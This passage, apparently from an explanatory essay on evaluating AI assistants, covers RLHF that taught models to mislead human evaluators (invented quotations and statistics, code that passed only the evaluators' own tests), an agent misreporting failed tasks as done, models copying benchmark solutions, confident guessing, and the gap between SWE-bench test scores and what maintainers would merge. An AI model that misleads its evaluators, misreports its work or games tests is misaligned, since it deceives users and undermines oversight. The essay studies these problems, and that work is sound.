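Perhaps users care more about saving effort than saving time. After METR's original trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some of them said working with AI took less effort, though one noticed no difference. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* suggests, half-jokingly, that making programmers feel good may be worth a 19% loss of productivity.

The experiments with everyday tasks support this to some extent. People whom Yu and colleagues randomly assigned to use AI reported less effort than people who worked alone, although the difference was smaller than others had predicted. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related study of 1,237 people, also found that AI reduced effort without saving time. In the two studies where Yu and colleagues let people choose, those who used AI reported slightly *more*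 effort. But people may turn to AI when they find a task hard, so the randomised comparison is better evidence of AI's effect.

Lower effort is a real benefit, and a trial that measures only time won't detect it. It may also help explain why people misjudge the time, since how long a job seems to take depends partly on how demanding it is. But METR asked the developers specifically about time, and their answers were wrong by 39 percentage points. A developer might prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones, but a manager who believes the developer's estimate and allows 80 minutes for the job will miss the deadline.

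## Fluent wrong answers: who notices them, and how scoring can make them costly

The developers in METR's trial misjudged how long their work took, but they could run their code to see whether it worked. Many users have no quick way to check an answer, and a wrong one that reads well is especially hard to catch. Companies also train assistants on people's judgements, so if people approve wrong answers that sound right, an assistant may learn to produce more of them.

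### Training on human approval

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People first rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. A developer who wants correct answers is therefore relying on a prediction of human approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

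In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who judge a model's answers. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who studied vague research questions.) The two small models they used, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, are long out of date, but few experiments have measured approval and correctness together with real people.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

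For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

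The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when their verdicts were right. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
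|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely improved. After training on task-specific verdicts, the evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time on the questions, which is worse than random guessing.

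The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't try less hard after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Most evaluators made more mistakes after the training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the setup), so a few easily fooled people can't explain the rise either.

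Wen and colleagues also looked at how the answers misled people. When asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the model before RLHF defended the wrong answer with a vague argument. After RLHF, it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's programs also became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first one.

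### A dispute over the training

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have had this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though the full passages averaged about 5,000. A language model they used to check classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage.

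The first model therefore rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer anyway. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It could still raise its reward by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the reward based on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage probably accounts for most of the gain.

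Wen's team replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, although the richest companies can probably afford to avoid this. They had also deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

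The critics have the stronger argument about the questions, because a company that wanted correct answers would try to give its models the relevant text. But the critics retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result is less affected. The code cut about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

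Nobody disputes that the evaluators approved more wrong answers after the training. The two sides' results are also compatible. Training favoured persuasion when the source of the reward couldn't check the answer, and accuracy when it could. In line with this, when Wen's team rewarded actual correctness, the models got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

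### Time and expertise

People can miss a wrong answer because they lack the time or knowledge to check it, or because they take a confident manner as evidence that the answer is right. More time helps a judge who was in a hurry, but it may do little for one who doesn't know what to look for.

Wen's evaluators didn't have enough time for the questions. They had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The people who originally established the right answers had no time limit. More time would presumably have lowered the error rates, but the researchers didn't test other limits. They also didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, so we can't tell from their results how much expertise would have helped.

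Data analysis, where people without statistical training can miss a mistake, offers some indirect evidence on expertise. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a site like Arena where people upload their own data and vote between two complete reports on it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. The researchers also asked three language models to choose between the reports in 500 of these comparisons.

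Each model judge agreed with the user about two-thirds of the time. When one report had more charts and other figures, users chose it in 69.7% of cases and the judges in 56.7% on average. The judges' written reasons put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct:

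| Who chose | Share choosing the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Users | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |

One of the reports analysed survival times. Such data usually include people who were still alive when the study ended, so their full survival time is unknown. Statisticians call this censoring, and a sound analysis has to allow for it. Two of the judges preferred a report partly because it allowed for censoring and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user chose the other report, which had stronger charts.

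This is weaker evidence against users than it looks. The models that judged which answers were "more correct" were the same ones that then voted, and no answer key exists. The users' figure is 15 of 37 choices, which could easily happen by chance if they had no preference. They may also have had good reasons to want clear charts, such as having to present the findings to colleagues.

Users gave "more accurate" as a reason in 48.5% of the votes that came with reasons, second only to "more complete" at 60.9%. But these users were reporting their impressions of accuracy. To measure how expertise affects people's ability to notice errors, researchers would need to plant known errors in reports and give statisticians and other readers the same time to find them.

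### Confidence taken as evidence

Even people with time and education can overlook errors that a quick search would reveal. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. Two other members of the team then rated the same answers and looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments.

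The evaluators tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. They also mixed up the criteria, so someone asked to rate correctness might comment on how detailed the answer was. They rarely objected to irrelevant material, such as a chatbot's suggestion of cherry blossom festivals for a mid-May trip to Japan, when the festivals would already be over.

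In the last round, the researchers included questions about things they had made up. One was about the changes introduced by a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist but then listed the changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the contradiction. They could have noticed it without further expertise by comparing the first part of the answer with the rest.

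The study had three evaluators, all from the same research team, so it can't show how common such lapses are. No one read shorter or plainer versions of the same answers for comparison, so the influence of length is the researchers' interpretation. A study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) supports that interpretation. According to Oliveira and colleagues' summary of it, people generally overestimate how reliable language models are, and both longer explanations and phrases such as "I am sure" make them more confident in an answer, even when it is less accurate.

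Length may matter less in a report than in a short answer. On DSArena, longer reports won more often, but word count had no clear effect once Sun and colleagues controlled for which model wrote each report and for other features, such as the number of figures and tables. Readers may be responding to signs of effort, which differ between kinds of work.

A confident tone is useful evidence that an answer is right only if models sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 142 factual questions and five models whose weights anyone can download, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedging phrase such as "I think" or "might".

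Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too, not much below the roughly 44% for all answers. A user who trusted only the unhedged answers would have been only slightly safer than one who trusted everything. An agent's report on its own work can mislead users in the same way. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users more often believed a failed task was done when the agent's final message misreported the result.

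### Why models guess

Models make confident errors partly because of how they learn. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from many examples, but no general rule will give it a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under simplified assumptions, the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

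This applies to the model before any further training, and a model that lacks a fact could still answer "I don't know." When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models for the fact that later training hasn't removed this habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

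p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. Students face the same incentive in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers.

Suppose two models correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, 76% to 70%, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none. A company that picks versions of its model by accuracy will keep choosing the one that guesses.

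Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work. They found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also cite results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

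The mathematics proves that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it can't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores. Training on human approval could also encourage guessing if people prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. In that case, changing the benchmarks would fix only part of the problem.

### A price for wrong answers

An evaluator can remove the incentive to guess by deducting points for errors. Suppose an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. The evaluator can then use these scores:

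- right answer: 1
- no answer: 0
- wrong answer: −t ÷ (1 − t)

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is more than zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

Both sides contain −p × t, which cancels and leaves p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy.

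Exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues mostly use a version that gives a model the same incentives but is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns nothing. If a blank answer earns 75% of the marks, for example, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure.

Consider two invented systems that each face 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. A is 13 points ahead on accuracy, but with a threshold of 75% the scores are

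A: 70 − 3 × 30 = −20

B: 57 − 3 × 3 = 48

A's negative score means that someone with this threshold would be better off with no assistant at all. The ranking depends on the threshold, though:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 57 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 56 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 30 |

The two systems tie at a threshold of 32.5%. A gives 40 more answers than B, with 13 more right ones and 27 more wrong ones, so only 32.5% of the extra answers are right. Choosing A over B makes sense only for someone who would act on an answer that is probably wrong.

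### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues applied such penalties to SimpleQA, using four models that newer versions have since replaced. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to give a final answer if it judges the two inconsistent. The table uses a penalty of 1, so each score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

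| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 61% | 9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 42% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 36% | 15% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 34% | 20% | 0.14 |

Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points lower on accuracy than GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it left about a third of the questions unanswered. With the penalty, it scored slightly higher than both. That small lead could be chance, and the researchers warn that they didn't design the test to compare the models fairly. Still, the accuracy gap was clearly a poor guide to how often each model would mislead someone.

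The consistency check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models, but all four scored better with it under even the mildest penalty the researchers used for wrong answers.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that only right answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, so some of its low score on the ordinary test came from caution rather than ignorance. Grok 4's score without the consistency check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told about a penalty of 1.

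The models also declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores unless they used the check. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models could follow an instruction to be more careful, but they misjudged which of their answers were likely to be right.

### Coverage and error

A system can make few mistakes because its answers are usually right or because it answers few questions, and a single score can hide which is true. Two other figures distinguish these cases. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. System A has 100% coverage and 30% selective risk, while System B has 60% coverage and 5% selective risk.

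Sadi and colleagues used both figures to study how models respond when a question lacks essential information. They asked each of 142 questions twice, once in full and once with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible response to the second version is to ask which chief the user means.

| Five models together | Full question | Subject removed |
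|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answers | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models answered far fewer questions, and more than half of the answers they gave were wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell by four points, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would think the models had coped well. The models stated their assumptions or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

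At a 50% threshold, these results give about 21 points per 100 full questions and −3 per 100 incomplete ones, so asking for clarification a third of the time did not make up for the bad guesses. At a 75% threshold, both scores are far below zero.

The rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Some questions came from a benchmark designed to provoke common misconceptions, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models never received. Without those 14, selective risk rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, so the pattern holds. The researchers tested no commercial models and ran the models capable of lengthy reasoning with as little reasoning as possible, so the best current systems may do better.

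The study also showed a practical difficulty with giving credit for abstention. Two people marked the answers and agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, against the study's rules. The researchers had to correct 247 labels. If they had relied on the markers' agreement, they would have penalised models for asking questions a careful assistant should ask.

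### Who decides the threshold

A system rewarded for abstaining can abstain too often. Suppose System C answers only the 10 easiest of the 100 questions, gets them all right and declines the other 90. Its selective risk is zero, so by that measure alone it beats System B, even though few people would want to use it. Sadi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage alongside selective risk.

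The penalty score handles System C better. At a threshold of 75%, C gets only 10 points against B's 48, because it earns nothing for the questions it declines. C overtakes B only when the threshold is very high. At 95%, each wrong answer loses 19 points, so B's three mistakes cancel out its 57 right answers and leave it with zero.

But somebody still has to choose the threshold, which is a judgement about values as much as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the safe load for a lift. Even for a single question, two users may reasonably disagree about how much risk to take.

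A user who can estimate the costs can work out a suitable threshold:

t = cost of a wrong answer ÷ (cost of a wrong answer + benefit of a right one)

Suppose a right answer saves 10 minutes of searching and a wrong one takes 30 minutes to discover and undo. The threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and System B is the better choice. If the user would notice a wrong answer immediately and lose only 2 minutes, the threshold is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, and System A is better. These calculations count an unanswered question as no loss. In an emergency, when any reasonable guess is better than no answer, the threshold should be lower.

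Kalai and colleagues reply that evaluators don't need to find one correct penalty, as long as they state the penalty in the question. The threshold for answering then becomes part of the specification, so an unstated rule can't explain a model's failure to adjust. Evaluators can also test several thresholds instead of arguing over one. They can keep ordinary accuracy as one of these tests, with an explicit instruction to guess.

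Stating the confidence threshold makes the test fair but less realistic, as proponents acknowledge, because people rarely tell an assistant how sure it must be. In ordinary use, an assistant has to infer from the request that a question about a drug dose calls for more caution than one about a film. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how much caution a question needs. Testing that judgment would require hidden penalties that vary by question, and evaluators would have to agree on how bad each error is.

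OpenAI, where Kalai works, argues in its own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that confident errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. No model will ever reach 100% accuracy, since some questions have no available answer, but a model can admit that it doesn't know even then. The SimpleQA results suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because a model must first recognise its uncertainty.

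Penalties also require someone to know which answers are wrong. SimpleQA has an answer key, but the reports on DSArena don't. A report may also contain forty correct figures and one serious mistake, so marking the whole report right, wrong or unanswered would give its reader very little information. If judges have to find mistakes by reading the reports, a fluent mistake they miss won't lower the system's score, however high the penalty.

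## Does passing a test mean the work is usable?

Fluent writing doesn't affect an automated grader's score, but a software change can pass every test and still be something nobody on the project would want to keep. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that AI companies have long used to report progress.

### How SWE-bench marks a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Users of such projects report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests with and without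 the fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests that will mark its work, which are of two kinds:

- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Every task has at least one.
- Others pass on the old code and should keep passing, to show that the change hasn't damaged anything else. Half the tasks have 51 or more of these.

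A change succeeds only if it passes all of these tests. For the invented login bug, a test of the first kind would submit an empty password. Tests of the second kind would detect that some staff can no longer sign in only if somebody had already written a test for their identity service.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual version, and by early 2026 the best models scored about 80% on it.

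Many changes that pass the tests behave differently from the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a tool that writes new tests to look for such differences and found one in 29.6% of passing changes. A difference isn't always a mistake, since an issue may allow several behaviours. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for actual mistakes by adding tests for code that the existing ones didn't reach, and by writing plausible but wrong fixes to see which errors the tests would miss. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the changes that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

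### Would the maintainers accept it?

More tests can't show whether a project's maintainers would want the code. For a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, and why.

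METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. This precaution matters because reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers' willingness to accept changes that had passed automated checks. The largest difference between AI-written and human-written changes was in refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source of some changes from their style.

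Maintainers also disagree with each other, and sometimes with decisions their own projects have made. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an acceptable change ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

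On average, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment divides the maintainer score by 0.68, so if *m* is the average unadjusted score, then *m* ÷ 0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, and *m* is about 22.7%.

| Average over five models | Score |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% |
| Maintainers would merge | 22.7% |
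| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 33.4% |

After the adjustment, maintainers would turn down about 42% of the changes that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The adjustment depends on only 47 human changes, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A true rate of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and 81% would widen it to about 30. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where a valid change had failed. That sample was small and not random, but even if 16% of the failing changes were valid, roughly the highest rate consistent with one case in 27, the gap would still be around 14 points.

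### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes didn't fix the problem in the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed many more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted few additional changes because much of the code that now passed was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

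Maintainers can have good reasons to reject code that works. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode*, where the task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

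Fussiness about style doesn't explain most of the gap METR found. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and METR recalculated the scores, counting changes as passing if they were at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human-written changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

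### One attempt, without feedback

Each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged agents' changes when the agents responded to reviewers and moved towards what the reviewers wanted. METR expects that better instructions alone could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. Some of the changes rejected in METR's study might therefore need only one comment from a maintainer, and others a complete rewrite.

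The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which probably helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tested newer models on its FrontierCode benchmark. The company had maintainers of 36 projects write down what they would require before merging a change. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The share of acceptable changes is at least as high as these scores, because an acceptable change can still lose points for quality. But the tasks are much larger than METR's, and Cognition doesn't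 give a tests-only score, so the results can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

### When the tests are wrong

The maintainers' verdicts suggest that test scores are too high. OpenAI's audits found many tests that make them too low.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on 138 Verified tasks that the company's older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). This means 16% of the tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed even if every unaudited task is sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

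If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But some models could pass flawed tasks because they had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, so their code and release notes easily end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue never clearly specified, and the model's reasoning referred to such a setting in a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one task's description and its fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores.

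It instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. Deng and Da (2025) had introduced the set in *SWE-Bench Pro* and described all the tasks as human-verified. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited those tasks too, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the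 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

The best model scored 80.3% on a benchmark in which 30% of tasks are broken, which is hard to explain by ordinary success alone. Passing every sound task would have earned it only 70%, so it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may have come from tests that were too easy or from lucky guesses about what the tests required. Some models had also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

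### Which way the flaws push the score

OpenAI describes four main kinds of flaw. The first two examples below come from its audit of Verified. The others come from *swe bench pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random Pro tasks.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue doesn't mention. | Too low, because working fixes fail |
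| Underspecified prompt | The original pull request fixed three issues. The model sees one of them, but the tests cover all three. | Too low, because models fail for not doing work nobody asked for |
| Low-coverage tests | People should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. | Too high, because incomplete fixes pass |
| Misleading prompt | The task asks for an "is not one of" rule, but the tests expect the wrong answer for a value that isn't on the list. | Usually too low, because following the instructions leads to failure |

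Most of these flaws arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown. Such tests can be adequate for the project but unfair to anyone who solves the problem differently. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage because it can reproduce the function name the tests expect.

The two audits of Pro disagree about which flaw is most common. The independent audit found mostly lenient tests, but OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main problem in only 9.4% of the public tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI's filter may have missed lenient tests because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes the tests isn't recorded as a failure. The independent audit also has a weakness, because the evidence it quotes is Claude's analysis of the tasks.

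Tests can fail correct solutions and pass wrong ones, and these errors can roughly cancel out in the overall score. Suppose an agent correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the tests fail 12 of its correct solutions and pass 12 wrong ones. It still scores 60%, but one in five of the changes that passed is wrong. Even a score that fairly reflects the agent's ability can therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular change works.

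This is also why METR and OpenAI can both be right. METR mostly examined changes that had passed tests and found many that maintainers didn't want, while OpenAI's first audit examined tasks that a model kept failing and found many that were unfair. Correcting only one of these errors would bias the score in the other direction.

### When a person has to use the answer

Software is unusual because a program can test the finished product. In other fields, evaluators often test the model alone and assume that people using it will perform equally well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,298 people in the UK.

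Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of common medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help however they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or a health website. Each participant read up to two descriptions, imagined being the patient, chose a response and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

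| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right response, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without the models chose the right response about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

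The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that participants left out necessary information, as in the vague requests in earlier experiments. They did so in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More good answers were lost afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

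The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Conventional tests would not have predicted these results. On some topics the models answered more than 80% of medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the corresponding case right. Simulated patients weren't much better predictors. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did well on different cases than real people did. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as PersonaCUABench, in which a language model plays the user.

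Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. A current model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation. The participants were also not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the answer. Neither the trial nor a higher exam score can show how well people would do with today's assistants.

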